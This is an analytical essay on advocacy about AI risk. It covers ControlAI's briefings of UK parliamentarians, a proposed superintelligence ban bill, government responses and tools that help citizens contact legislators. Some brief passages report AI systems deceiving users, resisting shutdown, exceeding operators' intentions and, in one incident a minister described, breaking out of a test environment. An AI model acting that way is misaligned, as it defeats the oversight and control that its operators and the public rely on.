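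The guide describes several drawbacks. A bill can fail at a dozen points before becoming law. When one does pass, several groups may claim credit, and an advocate may never learn whether their own work mattered. The guide's main example is California's SB 53. There are still few advocacy jobs, and it is easier to move from government into advocacy than the other way. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours only "sometimes" recommends the career, depending on how well it suits the person.

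Advocates can also harm their own cause. Legislators have little time, and a badly run meeting may make them less willing to see the next group. Public quarrels between campaigners can put off possible allies. 80,000 Hours rules out violence and law-breaking as immoral and ineffective. It also warns against too much caution, because an advocate who plays down the danger may waste the chance to explain it.

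In a footnote to its guide, 80,000 Hours declines to suggest which policies governments or companies should adopt, saying that experts disagree and well-meant policies can backfire. This is a reasonable position for a careers adviser whose readers may end up working for groups with opposing demands. The guide isn't completely neutral, since it counts transparency laws such as SB 53 as successes. But without recommending specific policies, the organisation could not easily run its own letter-writing campaign, because legislators would want to know which bill the letters were about.

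### Writing to politicians

80,000 Hours has asked its audience to write to politicians. The clearest request is in a newsletter article of 25 November 2026 by Rob Wiblin, who presents its podcast. Wiblin suggests seven ways to help for readers who cannot move into AI work full time. The first is telling friends and family about their worries, the second is speaking up on social media, and the third is contacting elected representatives. He recommends visiting representatives in person as well as writing and calling, because they take personal contact that required effort very seriously.

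80,000 Hours mainly asks people to take jobs that reduce the risks from AI, and it gives political action less prominence. Its main page on the subject, *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, presents politics as two possible careers, in advocacy and in American elections. Its 2026 strategy relies on explaining how to work on AI and helping people into the roles. When Qureshi asked Todd in May 2026 about people who were staying in their jobs, Todd's top suggestions were to donate, spread ideas and build political will. Todd wanted broad political support for a possible pause because companies were unlikely to pause voluntarily.

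Wiblin's reasoning is closer to that of a mass campaign. Wiblin thinks the public could have more influence on AI than the companies do, because politicians fear being blamed for a disaster that people had warned them about. The American government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue such a system, and the machines they need come from a handful of factories and sit in huge buildings at known addresses. On this view, the obstacle is that too few voters care enough, and a service for unusually able graduates cannot supply more of them.

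80,000 Hours usually tries to gain influence by changing who works in legislators' offices, ministries and AI companies. This is slower and harder to see than a letter from a constituent, which is meant to change what a legislator thinks voters want. An employee may influence dozens of decisions over several years, including technical ones that no voter will ever write in about. But employees answer to their employers, and 80,000 Hours cannot call on them all to support a bill in the week of a vote. Some people also end up working for the companies that other campaigners want to stop. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that somebody working at an AI company could accidentally do a lot of harm.

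At least one senior member of staff has argued that people who work on such problems full time should still do some ordinary politics. Michelle Hutchinson ran the organisation's advising team until 2025, when it chose her to direct its podcast. In *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to Pause AI UK*, Hutchinson (2026) argues that specialists should vote and protest themselves, because these cannot be delegated to someone better at them, as most tasks can. She also found the effect of political action hard to judge, partly because the law limits what charities may say about government and the rules are often unclear.

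Hutchinson had never written to her MP before June 2026, when PauseAI UK helped her arrange a meeting about making AI companies liable for the damage their models cause. She expected ten minutes, but the MP met with her and two other constituents for 45. The MP made no promise in the meeting but later signed the campaign's open letter.

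## How do campaigners persuade politicians in meetings?

Hutchinson met her MP as a constituent, which gave her a claim on the MP's time. Professional campaigners usually have no such claim, so they must first persuade politicians to meet them. ControlAI began doing this in the British Parliament in autumn 2024, when it had no contacts there.

Under its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI's staff design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a public position. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by Effective Altruism Forum user lgonza and a co-author, assesses the strategy.

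ControlAI's plan for persuading parliamentarians has five steps. Staff approach a politician who has probably never heard of them, give a briefing, and ask the politician to sign a campaign statement. They then encourage the signatory to speak publicly, and finally to act in Parliament by asking a question, calling a debate or proposing a law. This is an inside strategy, but ControlAI began without the relationships such strategies usually depend on.

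### Inside a briefing

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians and describes it in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, usually with a colleague. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and only staff attended the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

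British parliamentarians may have only two to five staff each to cover every subject, and they have little time to read technical papers. Many of those García Martínez met were surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive their users or resist being shut down without any engineer having programmed them to do so. Even leading experts do not know how to prevent this behaviour. American offices can know just as little. An advocate quoted by García Martínez, who writes as Mass_Driver, met a congressional district office director in April 2025 who wanted material explaining what a data centre is.

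Campaigners need to tell politicians what they can do about the danger as well as explain it. One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A single legislator cannot stop a global race to build superintelligence. García Martínez now brings up possible next steps earlier in the conversation. One is the campaign statement, which a politician can sign straight away.

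García Martínez gives every party the same message, since politicians would soon notice if ControlAI changed its story to suit them. A politician's party affected meetings less than García Martínez had expected. It mattered more whether the politician had studied computer science, had worked on problems that require countries to cooperate, such as climate change, or had a child working in technology.

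The rest of the advice is about earning trust. Advisers should wear a suit, admit when a question is outside their expertise, and say how certain they are. García Martínez once worried when a colleague accepted an MP's offer of coffee, because the queue was long and the meeting was already late. The colleague later explained that rushing through the talking points would have made them look like salespeople who planned to leave once they had a signature. This advice is plausible, but it is based on one practitioner's experience, and nobody has tested which of these habits win signatures.

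### The statement and the word "extinction"

The statement has three short paragraphs. The first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second contrasts specialised AI, which helps science, medicine and the economy, with superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

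When ControlAI showed the text to MPs and their staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez found this discouraging and at times believed them. ControlAI kept the word because its staff did not want to change leading experts' message about the danger. García Martínez also thinks campaigners should need much more evidence to give up a central message than to change a detail, and that objections from a few early readers were not enough.

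More than 100 parliamentarians later signed ControlAI's statement, so the early readers were wrong. But this does not show that the word "extinction" helped, because ControlAI did not offer other politicians a version without it. The statement is also easier to sign than one might expect from the word, because signatories only have to accept that experts have warned of extinction, rather than predict it themselves. The government had also already promised the regulation they call for.

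The statement also does not mention a ban on superintelligence, ControlAI's main demand. García Martínez writes that staff moved on to arguing for a ban as parliamentarians came to understand the issue better. The signatures therefore show how many politicians were willing to be associated with the warning, but not how many would vote for a ban.

### How the support grew

The first supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to be alone on a list. After about ten had signed, ControlAI gained more at a steady rate by giving more briefings. García Martínez reports that each new signature began to take less work at around 40 to 50 supporters. Supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and more constituents were using ControlAI's email tool to write to their MPs. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes,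 which made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate.

More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by 9 December 2025, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025). lgonza put the number at 125 on 5 May 2026, and Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (2026) still put it at "more than 125" on 30 July.

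ControlAI gained signatures more slowly after December 2025, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". It gained about eight a month in the year to December, about five a month from then until May, and perhaps very few between May and July. The July figure may have been out of date, and staff may have been spending more time helping existing supporters to act. Still, the faster growth that followed the first 40 to 50 supporters does not seem to have lasted.

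About three full-time advisers at ControlAI met politicians, out of a total staff of 9 to 15. By May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office. According to lgonza, about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign.

The rate leaves out politicians who signed by email without a meeting and those who signed in person before their meeting started, though both groups count towards the 125. Even if all 160 or so meetings had been with politicians who had yet to sign, a rate of 48.5% would have produced only about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so must have come some other way, perhaps through colleagues or, in a few cases, constituents' emails. The rate also covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more interested than those who ignored the invitation.

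### Is this unusually fast?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that it had recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in the group, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. The table gives their figures.

| Campaign | What it asked people to do | People recruited | Time | Staff working on politicians |
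|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 |
| Zero Hour | Back the Climate and Nature Bill | 246 parliamentarians | about 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 3–5 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Join a network with broad green principles | over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
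| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Sign open letters against net zero policies | about 50 politicians | about 3 years | 0.5–2, informally |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Sign a pledge for local councillors | 1,152 councillors | about 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledge to vote with the climate in mind | 223,737 voters | about 12 months | unknown |
| Results UK | Join all-party groups in Parliament | over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 |
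| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Sign a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

The researchers disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The researchers chose the eight campaigns by hand, aiming for variety. They picked well-known and fairly successful ones, which makes it harder for ControlAI to rank highly, but a different selection could have changed its ranking.

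The result also depends on who counts as a parliamentarian. ControlAI's 125 signatories include 32 members of the devolved legislatures, who cannot vote on a bill at Westminster. The other 93 are split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 are MPs, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour's total includes 192 MPs, which is also about 35 a year, and the People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in one year. ControlAI is ahead of Zero Hour only because it has signed up so many peers and devolved members.

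lgonza also estimates that ControlAI has recruited 8.9% of all parliamentarians, compared with the 6.8% of councillors who signed the Palestine pledge. The 8.9% appears to come from dividing all 125 signatories by the roughly 1,400 members of the Commons and Lords. Counting only the 93 who sit there gives about 6.6%. The choice of starting date matters too. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, and those three months would lower the overall rate from about 94 signatories a year to about 79.

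The claim about resources is too strong, because Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament. But ControlAI was at a real disadvantage because climate change and Britain's membership of the EU were familiar political issues when the other campaigns began, whereas few people in Parliament had thought about superintelligence. Its three advisers had no contacts, and they did well to get 93 members of the two Houses to sign anything about it.

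Winning signatures does not guarantee a law. The Big Ask began in May 2005, and 18 months later the government announced a Climate Change Bill, which became law in 2008. ControlAI had been campaigning for more than 18 months when its bill reached Parliament, and the government did not support the bill.

### From signatures to a bill

Some signatories later made public statements. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), one supporter quoted ControlAI's statement and suggested making the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, the regulator of the most powerful systems. The House of Lords then held two debates in January 2026. According to the official record, republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Fairfax opened the first, on 8 January, by warning that a superintelligent system would prevent people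 from switching it off.

The second debate, on 29 January, was about an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament, the peer who proposed the motion named ControlAI as part of an emerging coalition and urged the government to take the lead. Debates like these require a minister to reply but do not change the law.

The first attempt to change it was an amendment called NC12. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the organisation's help, and a cross-party group of MPs proposed adding it to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 18 March 2026. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on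 the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored the amendment, NC12. Any MP can propose an amendment, and in May the Commons had yet to discuss this one, although lgonza presents it as the first time Parliament had considered emergency powers of this kind. NC12 also deals with what happens after something has gone wrong. A power to switch off British data centres would not stop a company from training a dangerous system, and would be of little use against one running abroad.

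Sobel's next proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, was much stronger. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI wrote the bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and published it the day before Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, let the authorities monitor and restrict work that could lead to superintelligence, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

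The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously harm national security because it can displace, subvert or get around the human authorities. This definition excludes useful specialised AI, as ControlAI wants. But a regulator might struggle to tell whether a system has that ability before somebody builds it, so in practice much would depend on the controls on earlier stages of development.

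In the Commons, Sobel presented the ban as a matter of sovereignty more than of extinction. He said superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain needed to "take back control", a slogan from the Brexit campaign. This framing suits MPs, who may be more comfortable defending the country's independence than predicting the end of humanity.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP propose a law in a short speech. Backbenchers' bills rarely pass without government support, because the government controls most of Parliament's time. MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) points out.

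Three days later, ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the original statement, because signing it meant backing a specific bill that the government opposed. John McDonnell, a Labour MP, is an example of how ControlAI's sequence can work. He signed the statement, co-sponsored NC12 and then signed the letter. But he is a veteran of Labour's left who has often defied the party's leaders, and MPs who hope to become ministers have more to lose by doing so.

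The bill's second reading, when MPs debate its principles, was due on 13 November. Six days later, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed the statement, was due to open the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake would call for binding rules and for Britain to lead international cooperation.

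### How the government has responded

The government has taken the warnings more seriously over time, but has not accepted a ban. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, said in reply to an MP's question that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). By September 2026 Narayan was minister for AI and attended cabinet.

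On 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced the bill, Narayan told Parliament about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. In one, an agent had broken out of an isolated test environment. The minister argued that existing security measures and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented these incidents (*Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan, 2026). Narayan also pointed to £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. The statement did not include a plan for a ban.

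The government then said it would not back Sobel's bill, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Lord Goldsmith, who had signed the letter to Burnham, asked what discussions the government was having with other countries about international rules on superintelligence. The reply, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), described how British officials share research with their counterparts abroad but did not mention a treaty. On 23 September Narayan wrote to a committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he gave no examples and committed to none. In October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should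 go.

Burnham went further on 30 November, telling a committee of MPs that humans must remain in control of AI (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He proposed four principles for international talks: people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should be used for good. The principles are not binding, so the government has yet to do what ControlAI's first statement asked for, let alone ban superintelligence.

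Burnham attributed this change to a letter from the AI Security Institute and to conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The institute had warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. ControlAI's supporters had been pressing ministers about this danger for almost a year, and may have made it easier for Burnham to speak about it. But the institute and the companies can reach a prime minister without help from backbenchers, and companies meet ministers far more often than ControlAI does. The summer's incidents would also have worried the government without ControlAI.

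### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI uses the same approach abroad. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, by lgonza's count. The Canadian Parliament then held a series of hearings on superintelligence, which ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* credits to the organisation's work. ControlAI has since begun a Canadian campaign for a ban. It also briefs politicians in Germany, where its work is at an earlier stage.

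In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time campaigners met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices over about nine months. In Britain, García Martínez usually met the politicians themselves. American advisers mostly have to persuade an aide, who then has to persuade the legislator.

Congress has a bill similar to Sobel's. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would punish breaches of a ban with up to 20 years in prison and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Its definition of superintelligence is broader than the British bill's, because it covers any AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks, even if it poses no obvious threat to the state. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries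 on similar bans, but that does not show that it helped with this one.

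## How are citizens asked to contact their legislators?

ControlAI's advisers can explain superintelligence to a member of Congress, but only constituents can show that people in the member's district are worried about it. Campaigners offer constituents several ways to do this, from a petition that takes seconds to sign to a meeting that can take more than a month to arrange.

### Petitions

In ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*, signers call on their own government to "immediately introduce binding rules to prevent the development of dangerous AI models". More than 200,000 people have signed. Signing does not send a message to any legislator. ControlAI can mention the total in a briefing, but an MP cannot tell from it how many of the signers are constituents.

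A petition signature is more useful to ControlAI itself, which can then ask the signer to do more. Its mailing list also has more than 200,000 people, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About 30,000 people had contacted a lawmaker through ControlAI's tools by January 2026, so at most about one in seven petition signers had gone on to do so.

PauseAI's *Take action* lists petitions for a treaty and for a ban on superintelligence, but PauseAI is much more enthusiastic about writing to politicians: "emails are completely overpowered. Do it." Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, told other campaigners that "petitions are old news and everybody knows it" while advertising its own software for delivering messages to Congress.

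### Form emails

Most online tools produce form messages, meaning pre-written messages that many constituents send with little or no change. Users of the Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* enter some personal details, and the tool finds their representative and two senators and drafts a message to them. Users can edit the message before sending it. If an office replies, the Institute forwards the reply.

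The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* lets users pick which offices to contact and which issues to highlight, and the Center drafts an email to match. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* offers a choice of email, letter or telephone call, and ControlAI says each takes one to three minutes.

| | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details the user enters | Enough to identify the user's legislators | Email address and ZIP code, plus a home address for state legislators | Address in the US, postcode in the UK |
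| Who receives the message | One representative and two senators | Federal and state legislators whom the user selects | Members of Congress or the user's MP |
| Who writes the text | The Institute | The Center, around the user's chosen issues | ControlAI |
| Can the user edit it? | Yes | Yes | Yes in the version for other countries; ControlAI advertises no editing step for the US and UK |
| What it asks for | Action on unsafe AI development | Responsible development and regulation | A ban on superintelligence |

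The online contact tools need an address because legislators mainly want to hear from people who can vote for them. Fight for the Future needs a person's name, street address, email address and ZIP code to deliver a message to all three of their members of Congress. Each office receives an email in the constituent's name, though the wording may match hundreds of others.

The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* describes its emails as "personalized". The emails vary with the issues a user chooses from a list, but a personalised message usually means one that the constituent has written or substantially rewritten. A user who skips the editing box is sending a form message. After sending it, the user can share a ready-made post telling friends that the process was "honestly way easier than I expected".

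According to ControlAI's *Take Action*, the British tool asked MPs in 2025 to sign the campaign statement but did not yet ask them to support a ban. The American tool sent messages to senators.

People in other countries can copy and send an email from ControlAI's *Write to your representative*. The email describes warnings of extinction from company heads and leading scientists, and quotes the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Only in the sixth paragraph does it urge the politician to call publicly for new laws and help form a coalition to ban superintelligence. The email doesn't explain why the sender cares about the issue. It also contains a grammatical mistake, "it's most preeminent experts", which may reveal that the email is a template if senders don't correct it.

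ControlAI's *Ways to take action* advises people to be specific, mention relevant legislation or an upcoming vote, tell a personal story and follow up. A template for every country cannot name a bill, but it could follow some of this advice by leaving space for a personal story.

Users of PauseAI's *Email Builder* select a main concern and an action for the politician to take, such as organising a debate. They then fill in four kinds of blank, including one for something to thank the politician for, and send the email themselves. PauseAI also recommends reading about the politician and adding recent local news. In the standard text, which is about 500 words long, the user asks for treaty negotiations on "compute governance", a term many legislators will not know. It means control over the computing power that developers use to train AI.

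Long templates can also exceed the character limits on legislators' contact forms. The form on the North Dakota Legislature's *Contact Legislators* page lets people look up a bill and write to their district's legislators, but it allows only 1,000 characters. Neither ControlAI's template nor PauseAI's would fit.

### Letters and telephone calls

ControlAI prints letters and posts them to legislators on behalf of constituents. Americans enter an address in *Mail your Congress Members* to reach their representatives in Congress, and people in Britain enter a postcode in *Mail your MP*. Posting a letter used to take more effort than sending an email, but these letters take the constituent no longer than an email would. Staff who assume that constituents wrote the letters themselves will overestimate how strongly they feel.

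A phone call is harder to automate because the constituent has to talk to someone or leave a voicemail. The website 5 Calls gives people scripts for calling Congress, and ControlAI supplied the material for its page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill, H.R. 9917, would require AI companies to report serious safety incidents, submit systems for testing before release, and be able to slow down or shut off their models.

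The call is meant for the caller's representative, because senators cannot cosponsor a House bill. The script takes about half a minute to read aloud. Callers give their name, city and ZIP code, ask the legislator to cosponsor and support the bill, and give as their reason that AI may be advancing faster than people can understand it. This gives the office a constituent's position on a numbered bill, which is easy to record. Callers who reach voicemail are asked to leave their full street address so that staff count the call.

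This request is much weaker than ControlAI's main demand, because the Kill Switch Act would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. ControlAI says on its page about its American work that it rejects policies that do not address the risk of extinction, so it presumably thinks a working off switch addresses part of that risk. The bill also gives callers something a representative could agree to straight away.

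In June 2025 campaigners asked Americans to call and email both of their senators the same day about a budget bill that had reached the Senate. A House committee had added a provision that would stop states and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. This is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

The campaigners gave callers a script for asking their senators to speak out against the provision and raise a point of order, a formal objection that it broke the Senate's rules. The Byrd Rule lets senators object to parts of such a budget bill that have nothing to do with the budget. After calling their own senators, callers could try members of the Budget Committee and then the Senate's leaders. The campaigners told people to call their senators every day until the provision was gone.

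The request was urgent because senators were about to test the provision against that rule. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that Senator Ted Cruz expected to send it the following week to the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules. Some Republicans had already criticised the provision, and 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, had urged Congress to remove it. Callers could therefore add to this opposition while senators were still deciding. The Senate later removed the provision.

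The campaigners encouraged people to call Budget Committee members from other states, even though senators' staff have little reason to count callers who cannot vote for their senator. One reader doubted that daily calls about parliamentary procedure would change many minds, because even the ban's supporters already knew about the Byrd Rule. The reader suggested that callers talk about what the ban would do, which might persuade conservatives who care about states' rights.

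Campaigners sometimes time their appeals to the news rather than to a vote. In July 2026, after more than 1,000 AI company employees had signed an open letter about the pace of development, one supporter asked Americans to write to Congress that week, although there was no particular bill to mention. The supporter told people not to worry much about the details, because a staff member would probably just count them among the people who wanted AI regulated. Even if that is right, a legislator can satisfy those people by supporting almost any AI law.

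### MicroCommit and the number of messages

Many people would call or email their legislators if somebody reminded them and told them what to do, so MicroCommit sends volunteers short tasks. Torchbearer Community built it, and ControlAI recommends it to people who can spare five minutes a week. According to a reader's comment on an article by Hutchinson, the tasks come from ControlAI, PauseAI and others.

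Torchbearer Community's *Our impact* credits MicroCommit with more than 1,500 users, 8,500 "requests reviewed" and 140,000 messages to lawmakers "along with ControlAI". MicroCommit cannot have produced most of those messages alone. To send them all, its users would have had to average more than 90 each. If "requests reviewed" means tasks that users looked at, they averaged fewer than six each. Even if each task had led to messages to three members of Congress, the total would be only about 25,000.

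Judging by ControlAI's own figures, Torchbearer's figure of 140,000 seems to be an earlier count of messages sent mostly through ControlAI's tools. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives more than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people in the US and UK by January 2026. ControlAI's page about its American work gives a later count of more than 195,000. Adding Torchbearer's figure to either of these would probably count the same messages twice.

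The number of people is more informative than the number of messages, because an American who writes once to both senators and a representative sends three messages. The 30,000 people sent about five each. British subscribers made up about a quarter of ControlAI's mailing list but had sent only a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026, roughly 6% of all the messages. This is partly because a British voter has only one MP. All these totals of messages sent come from ControlAI or groups that work with it, and they do not show how many messages legislators read.

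### Meeting a legislator

A meeting takes the most effort from both the constituent and the office. Every American voter can ask for meetings with three congressional offices, usually through a form on the member's website. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide*, written for people who have never lobbied, recommends allowing four to six weeks between the request and the meeting, and telephoning if the office has not replied after two weeks.

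PauseAI recommends meeting staff from a member of Congress's Washington office, in person if possible and otherwise online. The member's district office is easier to visit, but its staff mostly help constituents with individual problems, while policy staff work in Washington. PauseAI advises constituents to look up the member's committees, statements about AI and supported bills before the meeting. Someone whose senator cares about employment, for example, might begin with jobs.

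The member will probably not be there. The constituent is more likely to meet one or two staff, for about 30 minutes. PauseAI suggests dividing the time as follows:

| Time | What the constituent does |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Introduces everyone and thanks the staff |
| 10 minutes | Explains the problem, why it matters personally and what lawmakers could do |
| 5 minutes | Makes one clear request, such as cosponsoring a bill |
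| 10 minutes | Asks about the member's views and priorities |

In PauseAI's sample story, a parent worries about their child's future because AI might help somebody make a dangerous pathogen, and asks their legislator to cosponsor a bill requiring outside tests of powerful AI. Staff will usually reply that they cannot speak for the legislator but will get back to the constituent. The constituent therefore repeats the request in a thank-you email right after the meeting, writes again two weeks later, and may ask for another meeting after a month.

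The long wait makes meetings a poor way to influence a sudden vote. PauseAI wants the meeting held at least one or two weeks before the decision, so a constituent has to request it five to eight weeks ahead. Few people who heard the appeal about state AI laws in June 2025 could have arranged a meeting in time for the Senate vote on 1 July, so phone calls suited that campaign better.

PauseAI US brings volunteers to Washington together, which makes it much easier for them to meet their legislators. Its *PauseCon US* set out a plan for volunteers to arrive on Saturday 11 April 2026 and spend Sunday training and preparing. On Monday they would meet their House and Senate offices, then join a protest outside the Capitol. They could use Tuesday for any meetings that did not fit on Monday.

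De Simone, who organises for PauseAI US and wrote its guide to meetings, reports in *A future worth fighting for* that dozens of people from 18 states took part in the meetings and asked for an international treaty to pause AI development. The volunteers met their own legislators, so they could have reached at most 36 of the 100 senators' offices. A participant's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, praises local organisers who kept following up with their representatives and reports that other volunteers planned to do the same.

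PauseAI US also trains local leaders to set up constituent meetings in their own districts, and has founded more than 50 local groups across 25 states. PauseAI's guide ranks district meetings below meetings with Washington staff, but volunteers can attend a district meeting without travelling across the country.

British constituents have a better chance of meeting their MP. PauseAI UK invited volunteers to Parliament on 23 June 2026 to ask for a law making AI companies liable when their models enable severe harms, such as cyberattacks on essential services. Volunteers emailed their MPs beforehand to arrange a time. Anyone whose MP had not replied could still come and fill in a green card, a request for an immediate meeting that is taken to the MP in the chamber.

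Michelle Hutchinson of 80,000 Hours met her MP, Anneliese Dodds, the Labour member for Oxford East, as part of this campaign. She said contacting an MP had seemed daunting, but PauseAI UK made it "shockingly smooth". The group supplied a draft email, a policy briefing and an open letter for the MP to sign. It also told her which entrance to use and what such conversations are usually like.

Dodds accepted the suggested day. She seemed to agree that existing AI rules were not enough, but her worries often differed from Hutchinson's. She made no commitment in the meeting because she had not yet read the open letter, but said she wanted to follow up.

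The meeting may have won Dodds's later signature on the liability letter, which was a good result for the campaign, but she was not a sceptic beforehand and was easier to persuade than most MPs would have been. She had spoken in a debate on AI safety the previous December, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), and ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists her as a supporter. An MP with no interest in AI might have offered only the ten minutes that Hutchinson expected.

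### A specimen message

A constituent without time for a meeting can still write something better than a template. The message below can be used to support or oppose any bill in the House of Representatives, and is short enough even for North Dakota's form.

> Subject: H.R. [number], [name of bill]
>
> Dear Representative [surname],
>
> I live at [street address, town, ZIP code], in your district. Please vote [for/against] H.R. [number], the [name of bill].
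>
> I run the office of a four-person plumbing firm. We use AI to answer customers' messages, and this bill would affect us because [one sentence].
>
> How do you intend to vote, and what is your main reason? Please reply to [email address].
>
> [Full name]

The address comes first because staff want to know whether the writer is a constituent before doing anything else with the message. In Britain, writers show this by giving their full postal address and postcode.

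A constituent should make only one request per message, so that whoever opens it can record it without interpreting it. Someone who is also worried about deepfakes and electricity bills should write about those another time, because a message on all three might be recorded as general concern about AI.

Citing the bill number prevents confusion between proposals with similar names, such as the AI LEAD Act, the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. If there is no bill, the writer can ask for another specific action, as PauseAI UK did with its open letter. PauseAI's American guide instead suggests asking the member to make AI safety a priority. A member can easily agree to that, and the constituent will struggle to tell whether anything has changed.

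The four-person plumbing firm is an example that nobody should copy, because many messages giving the same reason would look like a campaign. A personal reason shows that the writer has thought about the bill, and it may tell the office something new about the district. It doesn't have to be dramatic. A nurse, a parent and a retired programmer will each have a different one.

The question at the end makes it harder for the office to reply with only a thank-you letter. The office may still send one, or may say that the member has not decided. The constituent can then write again two weeks later, quote the question and ask it again.

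## Does contacting a legislator change what the legislator does?

Messages from constituents have changed votes in two American state legislatures. In each, researchers randomly chose which legislators would hear from constituents about a bill, and those who did were more likely to support it. Neither experiment took place in Congress or the British Parliament, and neither bill was about AI. ControlAI's emails to British MPs seem to have had a much smaller effect.

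### What an office does with a message

A member of the US House of Representatives may employ up to 18 permanent full-time staff, and a junior staffer often reads the mail. The staffer checks whether the sender lives in the district, identifies what they want, and records the message in a database. Staff then compile a report on the mail, often covering only the issues that drew the most messages. About two-thirds of congressional offices compile this report every week, and 8% never do. A hundred messages may therefore get an issue into the report if they arrive in one week, but not if they are spread over a year.

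In 2017, when Republicans in Congress were trying to repeal Barack Obama's health care law, one congressional office sorted the emails, calls and letters it received by whether the constituent wanted to keep the law, thought the repeal bill did not go far enough, or supported the bill. Staff added up each group and estimated that most of the people who had contacted them opposed the bill. This kind of count gives a letter that took an evening to write the same weight as a form email.

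Some messages get more attention than others. Staff often collect moving personal stories for the member to read. Social media posts tend to get less attention, because the people who handle them usually don't record the mail.

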